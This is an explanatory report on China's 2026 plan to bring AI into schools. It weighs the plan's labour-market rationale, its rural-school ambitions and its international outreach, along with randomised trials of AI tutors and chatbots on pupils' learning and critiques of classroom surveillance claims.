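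Lessons about AI may still be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to China. At the June Senate hearing, Joshua Jones, who runs a company that builds AI courses, argued that employers increasingly want workers with AI literacy. That reason applies in any country whose employers are adopting AI.

### Weak demand for graduates

The talent argument depends on China having good work for the people it trains. The same Bloomberg report that described a campaign for technological dominance also mentioned "a fragile labour market and elevated youth joblessness". China's education ministry had already urged universities to offer AI training to help students find jobs, so the programme can be seen partly as a response to a weak job market.

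The April plan supports this interpretation because it includes measures that a government facing a general shortage of graduates would need less. In measure 4, the Ministry of Education and its partners add AI to the "Double Thousand" programme, which began in March 2025 and aims to set up at least 1,000 short specialisms and 1,000 vocational courses to make students more employable. Measure 8 provides for software that recommends jobs to university students and for a national data platform that matches the supply of skilled people with demand.

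AI specialists can be scarce and well paid even while ordinary graduates struggle to find work. *China’s AI talent race is starting younger* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that AI talent commands a "huge premium" in China and that parents are paying for an early start. But school lessons mostly add to what ordinary graduates know, and a skill that every applicant has does little to help any of them stand out. Liu Wei, headmaster of the expensive Beijing boarding school that Reuters visited, expects only a small minority of his pupils to become AI scientists or engineers.

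Competition between pupils may also explain some of the enthusiasm for new classrooms. Just before the April plan appeared, ChinaTalk argued that university places are limited and that the party needs parents to feel their child is getting ahead. Impressive facilities quickly give parents that feeling without changing who gets into university. If that is right, part of the spending is meant to please parents, and a foreign government would gain little by copying that part.

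Whether AI skills raise output will depend heavily on employers. According to Man, more than 30 per cent of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue above 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025, mostly with workers who never studied it at school. The government is also trying to limit job losses. Bloomberg reported that Chinese courts had ruled in several recent cases that companies may not dismiss employees just to replace them with AI. These rulings may give companies less reason to adopt AI quickly.

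A child who is nine now will not look for graduate work until about 2039, so today's weak job market does not settle whether AI lessons will help that child find work. By then China will probably have fewer young workers because births have fallen, and a smaller workforce may need AI more. The job-market objection is strongest for the next few years, when many graduates will be competing for jobs whatever they learned about AI at school.

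### A model for schools short of teachers

The case for borrowing from China begins with rural schools, which in many countries struggle to attract qualified teachers, especially in mathematics, science and foreign languages. Good software could give a pupil in a remote village clear explanations and immediate practice in a subject that nobody at the school is qualified to teach. Once a government has paid to develop the software, adding another school costs relatively little.

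Under measure 1 of the plan, the state will help rural and remote schools use national platforms to offer AI courses. Under measure 6, it will promote intelligent technologies in rural schools and in the central and western regions to support independent study and the use of standard Chinese. In Man's article, Yi Dai, an assistant professor at the City University of Macau, compared the effort with the twentieth-century campaigns against illiteracy and called the plan "a powerful blueprint for the future". Macao is part of China, so this is not a foreign endorsement. Dai also cautioned that highly personalised learning could weaken pupils' resilience and the shared experience of a class.

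Funan County Qinqing High School, in rural Anhui province, is the most developed example in the foreign coverage. Most of its 4,000 pupils are children of migrant workers. Pupils study core subjects on tablets using AI-generated lessons, and when they get stuck, AI agents ask them questions instead of giving the answer. The school has added small-group projects so that pupils also work with each other. Its headmaster, Yang Tianliang, told Chen and Ning that this approach helped raise its university admission rate from below 60 per cent to 90 per cent in recent years.

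That would be a remarkable result, but Reuters could not verify the figures. The school may have admitted stronger pupils over the same period, or universities may have offered more places. A foreign ministry would want to know how similar schools in the county did without the tablets. The April plan also cannot explain the improvement, which began years earlier.

A country that borrowed Funan's approach would also be copying a school that is far from typical. Yang estimated that at least 200 other Chinese schools are trying similar systems. Two hundred schools the size of his would have about 800,000 pupils, or 0.4 per cent of China's primary and secondary pupils. Ted Mo Chen of the education technology company ClassIn told Reuters that few of the schools he had visited had integrated AI into the curriculum effectively. There are also doubts within China about how well such tools will reach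 the countryside.

Some parts of the Chinese programme would be easier to borrow than others. A ministry could translate and adapt the stages of the AI curriculum within a year or two. The national platform is harder to transfer because its lessons follow Chinese textbooks and exams. The authority to make thousands of local governments draw up plans comes from China's political system and would not transfer.

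### The Beijing conference in August

China presented its programme to foreign guests at the Global Smart Education Conference in Beijing in August 2026. Reporting on the conference, Xinhua wrote that large-scale experiments had put China "miles ahead of most peers". This was the agency's own judgement, and the foreign and international officials in its report spoke about other things.

Chen Qun, UNESCO's assistant director-general for education, listed problems facing schools worldwide, including underinvestment, geopolitical tensions and training that does not match the jobs available. Rabab Fatima, the UN's high representative for the least developed countries, said in a video address that using AI to make education more inclusive was an urgent task for all nations. In Xinhua's account, neither recommended China's approach.

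Mo'ale 'Otunuku, Tonga's minister for education and training, came closest to addressing what a small country might import. He said AI must not be reserved for the privileged few, which fits the hope of reaching poorer pupils. But he also urged nations to develop their own systems that respect indigenous languages and traditional knowledge, to avoid cultural homogenisation. A ready-made Chinese system would do more to meet his call for wider access than his call for locally developed systems.

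Xinhua paraphrased all three officials, so these summaries are in the agency's words. It wrote that "global academics" attended but quoted none from abroad. The report is reasonable evidence that international officials want to discuss AI in schools with China, but it gives no evidence that they consider China the leader.

The conference also launched a Global Smart School Initiative, through which schools can exchange methods and seek advice or certification. It began with examples from over a dozen schools in six countries, including China, Kenya, Serbia and the Netherlands. So the organisers presented good practice as coming from several countries.

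### How much iFLYTEK's hours are worth

The company iFLYTEK made the most specific claims at the conference. It says its Sparklight assistant saves each teacher four to seven hours a week, and Nie Xiaolin said it also cuts routine administrative work by 60 to 80 per cent and makes lesson preparation more than 60 per cent more efficient.

The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what they measure. If a teacher who spends ten hours a week preparing lessons becomes "60 per cent more efficient", that could mean she prepares 60 per cent more in each hour, so the same work takes six and a quarter hours. It could also mean the work takes 60 per cent less time, which is four hours.

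Xinhua does not report how many teachers took part in the trial, how long it lasted or how iFLYTEK measured the time. Teachers who volunteer to test new software are often keener on it than their colleagues, and people who estimate how much time they saved may forget the time they spent correcting the output. Without a comparison group, the company also cannot rule out that the result reflects a quieter part of the term.

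The claim is still plausible. Much of a teacher's paperwork is repetitive, and an AI assistant that drafts messages to parents and fills in forms could easily save a few hours a week. The figures justify an independent trial with several hundred teachers, half of them chosen at random to use the software, but not a national purchase. They also do not show that China is ahead, because teachers elsewhere use AI for many of the same tasks.

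### Shared courses and a say in the rules

Measure 15 of the April plan sets out how China intends to spread its approach. The ministries want to keep holding international conferences on digital education, strengthen three international alliances and pursue cooperation "by country and by region". They also plan to share AI courses in several languages, large models built for education, and AI agents.

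They do not say on what terms. A government that receives a course as a set of files can edit it or stop using it at any time. If its schools depend on a model that runs on a Chinese company's servers, it has to consider the price after the first few years, where pupils' data goes, and what happens if relations with China deteriorate. Under measure 10, the state will strengthen the "value alignment" of its education models, so a foreign buyer would also want to know whose values those are.

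China's outreach began before the April plan. The Australian Department of Education noted a "marked increase" in Chinese requests for international cooperation after Beijing published its long-term education plan in January 2025. At the August conference, vice minister Ren Youqun called on countries to build platforms for sharing digital resources and to improve teachers' digital skills together.

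Under the second half of measure 15, China intends to "deeply participate" in setting international agendas, rules and standards for AI education through organisations such as UNESCO. UNESCO's recommendations do not bind its members, but an education ministry with few specialists may well use them as a starting point for its own curriculum or software requirements. If the recommendations resembled China's own rules, Chinese publishers and technology companies would have to change their products less before selling them abroad. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, which would give it less say in the drafting.

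Foreign governments could feel this influence well before any advantage China gains from a better-trained generation. Officials can agree on a standard in a year or two, but the first children to have AI lessons throughout their schooling will not finish until the late 2030s.

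## The case against AI for young children and what experiments show

In *Teach AI in Prison, Not Primary School*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues that much of Asia is making the mistake of bringing AI into schools because rivals are doing so, without asking whether children learn more with it. Thorbecke, who writes about Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, published the column on 9 April, the day before China's education ministry posted the April plan. She was responding to the wider push in the region, including China's "AI+" policy of 2025 and Singapore's decision to introduce AI in the fourth year of primary school.

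### Convenience and effort

Thorbecke's central argument is that children learn through repetition and struggle, so an AI tool that offers convenience by removing the effort will tend to remove the learning too. She adds that primary pupils' brains are still developing and that researchers know little about AI's long-term effects. She concludes that schools should introduce AI late and keep it out of primary classrooms. In the full text, which Jewish World Review reprinted on 14 April as *AI should be taught in prisons, not primary schools*, she suggests teaching AI skills to adults who need them for work, and gives the example of a Singaporean plan to offer AI courses to elderly prisoners.

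She says governments go ahead anyway because officials are afraid of missing out, technology companies want customers, and parents worry about their children's future jobs. Asian parents already spend heavily on schooling. Thorbecke cites a Stanford study which found that frugal Chinese households spent more than 17 per cent of their annual income on education before Beijing's 2021 crackdown on private tutoring. She expects most of the gains to go to technology companies, while pupils become "guinea pigs".

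These motives are a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not sell the product, but they do not show that the tools fail. Textbook publishers also profit from schools, and children still learn from textbooks.

The claim that convenience reduces learning is more debatable. A child learns nothing from some kinds of effort, such as waiting twenty minutes for the teacher to explain one step of a long division. A tool that explains the step at once leaves more time for practice, but if it does the whole division, the child has nothing left to practise. Convenience harms learning only when it removes effort the child would learn from, and researchers can test when that happens.

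Thorbecke's evidence is uneven. She points out that Singapore topped the OECD's PISA tests before its ten-year-olds had any AI lessons. This shows that children can do very well without AI, but not that they would do worse with it. She also writes that Generation Z is the first generation to be less cognitively capable than the one before. Even if that is right, classroom screens may not be the cause, because young people today differ from their parents in many other ways. Her best evidence is a study in which people who had learned with ChatGPT "scored significantly lower" on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had used traditional methods. A delayed test without the tool is the right way to check her argument, because it measures what people remember.

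### Performance and mastery

The Estonian learning scientist Grete Arro makes a related but more precise objection in a commentary for the 2026 Estonian Human Development Report. She distinguishes performance from mastery. A pupil who hands in a flawless essay has performed well, but she has mastered the subject only if she can explain the argument without help and apply it to a new case. AI can improve the essay without improving the pupil's understanding, which Arro compares to a physical education teacher running laps for the class.

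Pupils often fail to notice the difference because, Arro writes, they tend to judge how well they are learning by how easy or pleasant it feels, although effortful learning is more effective. Grades make the problem worse, because a pupil who would lose marks for a mistake on a seemingly pointless assignment has a good reason to ask a chatbot for a perfect answer. Arro thinks schools were rewarding performance over mastery for decades before AI, so banning chatbots would not fix the underlying problem.

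Her conclusion is also milder than Thorbecke's. She thinks AI could support a pupil with a particular difficulty, such as staying focused on a task, until the pupil no longer needs the help. She would use it mainly when no expert teacher or classmate is available, and only for part of a pupil's study time. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, by contrast, calls for integrating AI into "every element, stage and scenario of education", according to The Star's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026).

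Both objections are about teaching with AI, and they give little reason to oppose teaching about AI, although Thorbecke includes Beijing's AI courses in her complaint. A child who works out why an image generator drew the wrong thing is making the kind of effort she wants to protect, and six hours of such lessons a year cannot displace much reading or arithmetic. Some lessons involve both teaching with AI and teaching about it. The Star reported that pupils in AI literacy classes in Wenzhou, a city in eastern China, used generative AI to create digital avatars that present the city's culture in the local dialect. The pupils probably learned more if they had to find out about the culture themselves than if they let the software supply it.

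The Chinese government already accepts part of the objection, since its May 2025 guidelines limit primary pupils' unsupervised use of generative AI. Supervised use and software built for schools, such as the April plan's learning companions, remain in dispute.

### Personalised exercises in Chinese primary schools

The newest trial is also one of the closest to what the plan proposes for young pupils. In *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 315 primary school classes in rural China, with 8,647 pupils, to one of three groups. One group practised with software that used AI to tailor its instruction to each pupil, another used learning software that did not adapt, and the third did other educational activities without learning software. According to the trial's registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech*, the pupils were in grades 4 to 6 at 105 schools,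 which would make most of them nine to twelve years old.

The AI software did not significantly raise achievement, and the trial was large enough for the researchers to rule out any more than a trivial gain. The result was the same for easy and difficult questions, and for weak and strong pupils. Pupils in the middle third of the class may have learned less than they would have with the ordinary software.

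Measures 6 and 12 of the April plan include personalised learning. Ma and colleagues tested an existing version in ordinary rural schools, and it made no useful difference. A better system might do more, but the ministries have published no evidence that theirs does.

The trial does not support Thorbecke's fears either, because pupils who used the AI software did not clearly fall behind. Such software also gives a child little chance to avoid the work. It adapts the instruction but leaves the exercises to the child, whereas a chatbot will do them on request.

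### When pupils can ask for the answer

Most experiments with chatbots report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group to ahead of about 58 per cent of it. That is a good result by the standards of education research. The median effect was 0.10 in a review of 747 randomised trials of all kinds of school programmes.

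Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested an ordinary chatbot with 211 undergraduates, aged about 20, at Middlebury College, a selective American college. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. All the students then took a short test without AI, and another a week later.

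The students who had been allowed AI scored higher on both tests, by 0.28 standard deviations on the day (about a third of a question out of five) and 0.21 a week later (four-tenths of a question out of ten). The first result may overstate the gain, because some students broke the rules and looked up answers during the test. Leaving out those who admitted it lowers the gain to 0.15. No one broke the rules a week later, but that gain is less certain statistically and could be due to chance.

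The researchers also read the chat logs. Students who had mostly asked AI to explain things still had an advantage a week later. Those who had it do the writing submitted by far the best essays on the day, but a week later, without AI, they wrote no better than students who had never had it. This laboratory result matches Arro's distinction between performance and mastery. However, only seven students used AI purely to do the work, and because they chose to use it that way, they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

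Nearly everyone in this experiment studied for the full 35 minutes, so AI could not save the students much time. Pupils doing homework, however, can use it to finish early. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied what happens when they do, using 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) in one county in central China. In a June 2025 survey, the pupils reported when they had first used generative AI. About 80 per cent had used it by then, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

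This was not a randomised trial, because no one assigned the pupils to use AI. The researchers compared the change in each new AI user's results with the change over the same months among pupils who never started using it. Before any of them used AI, the two groups had almost identical scores.

After about six months, the users' homework scores had risen by 18 per cent and the time they spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 per cent, so a pupil who would otherwise have scored 70 would have scored 56. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 24 per cent lower in the entrance exam for senior secondary school and 18 per cent lower in the university entrance exam.

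The losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework unusually fast, apparently because a chatbot was doing it. After more than five months of use, 81 per cent of users were finishing this fast. Users who still spent as long on homework as other pupils got similar exam results. Exam scores fell by about 5 per cent among pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week, and by about 30 per cent among those who used it for five hours or more.

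These losses are large enough to raise doubts. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, although averaging across subjects accounts for part of that figure. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, called the study careful and rigorous but raised another possible cause. Many Chinese parents move away for work, and a child whose parents leave may both turn to AI and do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues had considered such sudden shocks. They found only five pupils without AI whose scores fell by more than 20 per cent in six months for any reason, so family upheavals can explain very little of the loss.

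The starting dates are a weaker point. The researchers follow one group of pupils who said they began using generative AI in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A few may have used earlier tools, but some probably misremembered. The researchers argue that dates that are too early would only make the damage seem to build up more slowly. That is reasonable for the monthly exams, but the two-year estimates are less secure because they depend on the few pupils who reported starting by mid-2023.

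The damage is also surprisingly large, given that faster homework cut the pupils' total study time by only 5 to 6 per cent. The researchers suggest that homework is an especially effective form of practice and that these pupils may have handed other schoolwork to AI as well. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its exact size.

A randomised trial in Turkey gives good reason to believe that the effect runs in the direction critics claim. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils learning mathematics. In practice sessions, one group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A second group used a guarded tutor built on the same model, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead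 of answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the control group had only its usual resources, such as the textbook. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group, and pupils with the guarded tutor did 127 per cent better. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot did 17 per cent worse than the control group. For example, if the control group solved 20 out of 100 practice problems, the plain chatbot group would solve about 30 and the guarded tutor group about 45. If the control group then scored 30 out of 100 in the exam, the plain chatbot group would score about 25.

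Pupils with the guarded tutor would score about 30, the same as the control group. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that they did much better in practice but no better on the test. The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 0.19 standard deviations. The guarded tutor lowered them by 0.01, which is effectively zero, so its hints prevented the harm but produced no extra learning.

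The Turkish pupils practised and took the exam within the same 90-minute session, so the trial measured an immediate effect. A parent or teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked very well. According to Strömberg and colleagues' summary of the trial, the pupils who used AI also misjudged its effect, doing worse in the exam without thinking they had learned less.

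### Tutors that hold back the answer

If the problem is that chatbots do pupils' work for them, a natural solution is to build one that refuses to. Khan Academy, an American non-profit that offers free online lessons, designed its AI tutor Khanmigo to ask guiding questions and give hints instead. For *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils, mostly aged 11 to 14, were below the expected level for their grade. The researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included mathematics software without a conversational tutor.

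The programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group to ahead of about 53 per cent of it. The estimated gain for pupils who took part for a full year was 0.14. These gains are modest but real, and the programme costs only about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring has much larger effects but often costs several thousand dollars. Thorbecke suggests spending the money for AI pilots on human teachers instead, but $15 per pupil would pay for few teachers.

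The AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have contributed very little. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy exercises without AI. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and asked for its help in only 17 per cent of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt. Khan Academy's leaders have described the tutor as "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned it to start automatically.

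Taken with the results from Turkey and central China, this suggests that pupils readily use a chatbot that saves them effort, though they learn less from it, and tend to ignore one that demands effort. Neither Thorbecke nor the Chinese ministries discuss this problem. A school can provide a well-designed learning companion, as measure 6 proposes, but a child with homework to finish will still have an ordinary chatbot on their phone. Keeping AI out of primary classrooms, as Thorbecke wants, would not change that either.

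Pupils seem to use an AI tutor with guardrails when a teacher builds lessons around it. In a trial with 1,763 junior-secondary pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, teachers used Guided Learning in mathematics lessons for eight weeks. This mode of Google's Gemini chatbot favours questions over answers. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reported a gain of 0.258 standard deviations over the control group. About 69 per cent of the pupils used the tool as much as the organisers had hoped. The share of questions that simply asked for a solution fell from 25 per cent in the first week to 10 per cent in the last.

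Google helped run this trial of its own product, which is the sort of interest Thorbecke warns about. But it registered the trial's design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. A more serious problem is that some of the gain may have come from better teaching rather than from the pupils' conversations with the chatbot. Teachers designed the lessons, led the discussions and used Gemini to find new ways of explaining topics such as fractions. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most, which is a poor outcome for a tool meant to help those who are behind.

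The World Bank's trial in Nigeria raises a similar question. Researchers offered teenagers at nine public secondary schools in Edo State a six-week after-school programme, according to their account on VoxDev. The pupils used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to work on their English, with teachers guiding the sessions. Each session ended with a short reflection exercise, according to ICTworks. When the programme ended in the summer of 2024, pupils took a pen-and-paper test of English, knowledge of AI and digital skills. Those who had won a place by lottery did better in all three than those who had not, according to a World Bank text quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the AI virtual tutor* (2025).

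The overall gain was 0.31 standard deviations, a large effect for six weeks. That figure also counts knowledge of AI and digital skills, which pupils who never attended had less chance to pick up. Contractor and Reyes, who list the trial among earlier experiments and give its sample as 759 pupils, use lower estimates of 0.24 and 0.21. Pupils in the programme also had six weeks of extra lessons with a teacher, unlike the comparison group. A fairer test of the chatbot would have given the comparison group the same number of sessions with a teacher but no AI. The trial does show that adding such a programme can improve pupils' English, which may be enough evidence for a ministry short of teachers.

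In a British trial, the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi compared human tutors with an AI model adapted for teaching (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). The trial involved 165 pupils at five secondary schools. When a pupil got stuck in mathematics, the platform opened a text chat with either a human tutor or the AI, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils who had the AI's help then solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7 per cent for those with a human tutor alone. This is a strong result for the AI's explanations. But a school that used this system would still need a tutor to check the AI's messages, and the pupils did not have to decide to ask for help, which is where the Tennessee pupils fell short.

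These results fit only part of Arro's advice. She would keep AI mainly for times when no teacher or classmate is present, but the pupils in Sierra Leone and Nigeria gained while a teacher was in the room. The evidence from central China does support her worry that pupils working alone will delegate their thinking. A teacher's presence may help mainly by making it harder for pupils to hand their work to the chatbot.

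### When the teacher uses AI

Teachers' use of AI can also affect pupils who don't use it themselves. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish trial, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 middle- and high-school pupils at a Turkish chain of private schools. They randomly selected some of the teachers to receive an AI assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, those teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*.

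Pupils of teachers in the treatment group found their classes slightly less enjoyable, interesting and important than pupils in the control group did. Average achievement did not change, but it fell in classes of teachers whose pupils had lower marks before the trial. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI produces while weaker ones use it as it is, but the researchers did not observe lessons, so they could not confirm this. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial may understate the difference between using AI and not using it.

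Measure 7 of the April plan promotes this kind of lesson preparation, and the company iFLYTEK markets its assistant by the hours it saves. The Turkish trial suggests that a school should also check how AI affects the quality of the lessons. Saving a weak teacher five hours a week is not worthwhile if the pupils learn less, and weak teachers are common in the rural schools that the plan is most intended to help.

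### What an average can hide

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 earlier experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. On average, those who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than those who had not, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. At first sight, this contradicts Thorbecke.

The average, however, combines results for tutors that withhold answers and chatbots that do not, and for learners ranging from secondary pupils to adults. Contractor and Reyes also looked at six experiments in which researchers steered some learners towards using the same AI tool well, for example by making it withhold answers or requiring pupils to take notes. In four, the steered learners did better in later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did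 not raise their exam scores, so telling pupils to use AI sensibly may not be enough.

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* for 2026 reaches a similar view. It finds better outcomes from tools designed for education than from general chatbots and warns against replacing "productive struggle", according to Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*. The warning is close to Thorbecke's argument, but the OECD uses it to favour certain tools rather than to keep AI away from children.

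In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published an analysis that combined 51 studies and found that ChatGPT had a "large positive impact" on learning. Other papers cited it more than 500 times. Springer Nature retracted it about a year later because of discrepancies in the analysis, according to TechSpot's *Major ChatGPT education study retracted after flaws found*. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh said that the paper seemed to mix very poor studies with others that were too different to compare. Views of AI in schools that were based on this paper deserve much less weight.

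### Young children, later years and whole school systems

Most of the pupils in these trials were over 11, while Thorbecke's argument is about children in primary school. Stanford SCALE's *Elementary (PK5)*, an index of research on AI in education, listed 405 entries for this younger age group in December 2026. But some of these are papers that define terms or classify research, and large trials such as the one by Ma and colleagues are rare.

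The smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, an article on primary mathematics teaching, describes a study in which primary pupils got better at word problems with a ChatGPT-based system that guided them step by step. The article also warns that younger children are still learning to monitor their own thinking and may be less able to question what a chatbot tells them. Oreopoulos and Low describe an adaptive reading platform that pupils in American elementary schools used for only minutes a week, despite having time set aside for it. Pupils used it more when human tutors encouraged them to, but their reading did not improve.

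The results for teenagers may not apply to younger children. In the central Chinese county, monthly exam scores fell by 24 per cent among lower-secondary pupils who used AI and by 17 per cent among upper-secondary ones. Teachers there told the researchers that the older pupils had more supervised work and stricter limits on AI. The gap may therefore be due to supervision rather than age, and does not necessarily mean that eight-year-olds would be harmed more. Eight-year-olds also read and type slowly, which makes a text chatbot harder to use for both cheating and learning. Voice systems could remove that barrier, so trials with text alone may not predict much about the next generation of tools.

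The longest of these experiments, in Tennessee, ran for two years, and most of the others lasted weeks or less. But Thorbecke fears that AI will change how minds develop over a whole childhood. Researchers who began a trial with seven-year-olds in 2026 could not test them at 15 until 2034, when the AI in the trial would be long out of date. Even within two years, Khan Academy changed how its tutor appeared on the screen while Oreopoulos and Low were still collecting data. The lack of long-term evidence is a reason for caution with young children, as Thorbecke says, and it will remain one for many years.

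Early harm may also shrink as people adapt. Strömberg and colleagues found that the exam losses five months after pupils started using AI fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in June 2025. They think pupils or teachers were slowly adjusting. A loss of 16 per cent is still severe, but the trend suggests that the harm depends partly on how schools respond.

Trials are also a poor guide to what happens when a whole country adopts a tool. In a trial, a few classes receive new software along with training and attention from researchers, while exams and homework stay the same. In a national programme, most schools would get less help, and teachers might replace homework that a chatbot can do with practice in the classroom, where they can watch it. That could protect learning better than any change to the software, and no trial of a single tool would detect it. The effects could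 also add up. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average exam score in the county by 9.9 per cent. Individual teachers might have missed this, since each saw results in only one subject.

Two trials registered in China address some of these gaps. Researchers led from Peking University designed *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Performance* (2025) to measure how AI homework support and guidance for parents affect primary pupils' test scores and study habits in three counties of Shaanxi province, and scheduled it to run from December 2025 to July 2026. Chen et al. (2026), in *Learning with Machines*, plan to give ninth-graders in eight rural middle schools daily two-hour sessions with the chatbot Doubao, in a fixed sequence that starts with a short test followed by guided practice. Pupils in the central Chinese county were already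 using Doubao, among other chatbots, on their own. If the ninth-graders learn more from it under supervision, schools could make good use of a tool that many of their pupils already have. The Shaanxi trial is closer to Thorbecke's question because it involves primary pupils and homework, which older children readily hand over to AI.

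## Concerns about surveillance, ideology and unequal schools

China specialists abroad worry about what schools will record about children and what the software will teach them about politics, and they doubt that much of the programme will reach poor villages. The longest of these critiques is *China's AI Education Experiment*, which ChinaTalk had published by 6 April 2026, four days before the education ministry posted the April plan. It therefore deals with earlier documents, mainly a white paper on "smart education" that the ministry released in May 2025 and another on AI in education that Alibaba Cloud, part of the technology company Alibaba, released a month later.

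CSET's editors worked from the April plan itself, but their only criticism is a few words about "improving the effectiveness of classroom surveillance" in the note above their July translation.

### What the ministries want to record

"Surveillance" is the editors' own term for the plan's clauses on pupil records and profiles (measures 6 and 12), analysis of teaching (measure 7) and campus monitoring (measure 8).

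Under Measure 10, China's Ministry of Education and its partners want a data network that crosses government departments, regions and platforms, updated from sources that include "terminal devices". In principle, an exercise a child completes on a school tablet could end up in a national database. The ministries do not say which data would be stored there or whether it would include names.

CSET's phrase fits teachers better than pupils. The plan's clause on classroom analysis is about teaching, and its stated purpose is to help teachers improve. The ministries did not order schools to watch pupils in class, and no clause mentions faces, emotions, attention or psychological screening. But the editors made a reasonable inference about what the equipment will do, because a camera that films a lesson usually films the class too, and software that assesses teaching will probably analyse how pupils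 respond.

The ministry's 2025 white paper went further, in a passage that ChinaTalk translates as a call to "comprehensively monitor" pupils' studies, practical activities and daily lives. The Chinese verb, *zhangwo*, is closer to "get a full picture of", which sounds less sinister, but a school would have to collect much the same data for either purpose.

### Three pilot schools

ChinaTalk says at the start of its study that pilot schools already monitor children's facial expressions and screen them for psychological problems. Its detailed examples come from a white paper by Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba has government contracts for school technology. ChinaTalk first attributed some of this material to the education ministry and corrected the mistake after a reader questioned it. It then looked for other evidence on each school and put the results in a footnote.

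| School | Alibaba Cloud's description | What ChinaTalk found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Guanggu No. 9 Primary School, Wuhan | AI assessed more than 800 pupils and identified 15 with unhealthy emotional fluctuations and 3 with serious psychological problems | Occasional screening by a machine that analyses facial expressions; the write-up resembles publicity for the university that owns it |
| Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary School, Beijing | Systems build profiles from pupils' work and behaviour and analyse their emotional states | A genuine test site for AI, but other news coverage does not mention profiles built on biometric data |
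| Shuanglin Primary School, Chengdu | Cameras record behaviour and expressions to judge attention | AI in some lessons, but no other source for the cameras |

The example of monitoring facial expressions in lessons therefore has the least support. ChinaTalk itself concludes that the hardware is nowhere near a panopticon, and finds it more telling that the white papers present such monitoring as desirable.

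The machine in the Wuhan example could be missing most of the unhappy pupils. It flagged 18 out of about 800, or roughly 2 per cent, while Stanford researchers cited by ChinaTalk found depression in 17.6 per cent of pupils at Chinese boarding schools. The difference could also arise because primary pupils in a large city may well be happier than children who live at school. In its account, Alibaba Cloud does not say whether a psychologist confirmed any of the 18 cases. ChinaTalk warns of the opposite error, in which a school takes a child out of class and questions her about her feelings because an administrator has a target to meet.

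### Selwyn's warning

Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University in Melbourne, followed Western reports about technology in Chinese schools for a year. In *The future of EdTech in schools?*, he warned in January 2019 that many such stories turned out to describe one or two schools or a company's sales pitch, or to exaggerate something quite simple. One popular story was about a high school in Hangzhou with three cameras in a classroom. The system's developers claimed it could detect whether pupils were happy, angry or scared.

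The undated article *China Deploys AI Surveillance in Schools, Monitors 400,000 Students' Emotions*, on the website AI Productivity, takes the number in its headline from ChinaTalk's study. In that study, 400,000 is the number of pupils included in a contract between iFLYTEK and the city of Bengbu. ChinaTalk describes iFLYTEK's main classroom products as covering everything from lesson preparation to grading, but it does not report that anyone in Bengbu monitors emotions.

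The article contains other mistakes. It has a section headed "Smart Cameras in Every Classroom", and it moves the monitoring of facial expressions to a Shenzhen school that ChinaTalk had listed for grading artwork. It also claims that the education ministry cited a figure on developmental delays among rural toddlers when it announced its 2025 programme, but the researchers published that figure six months later.

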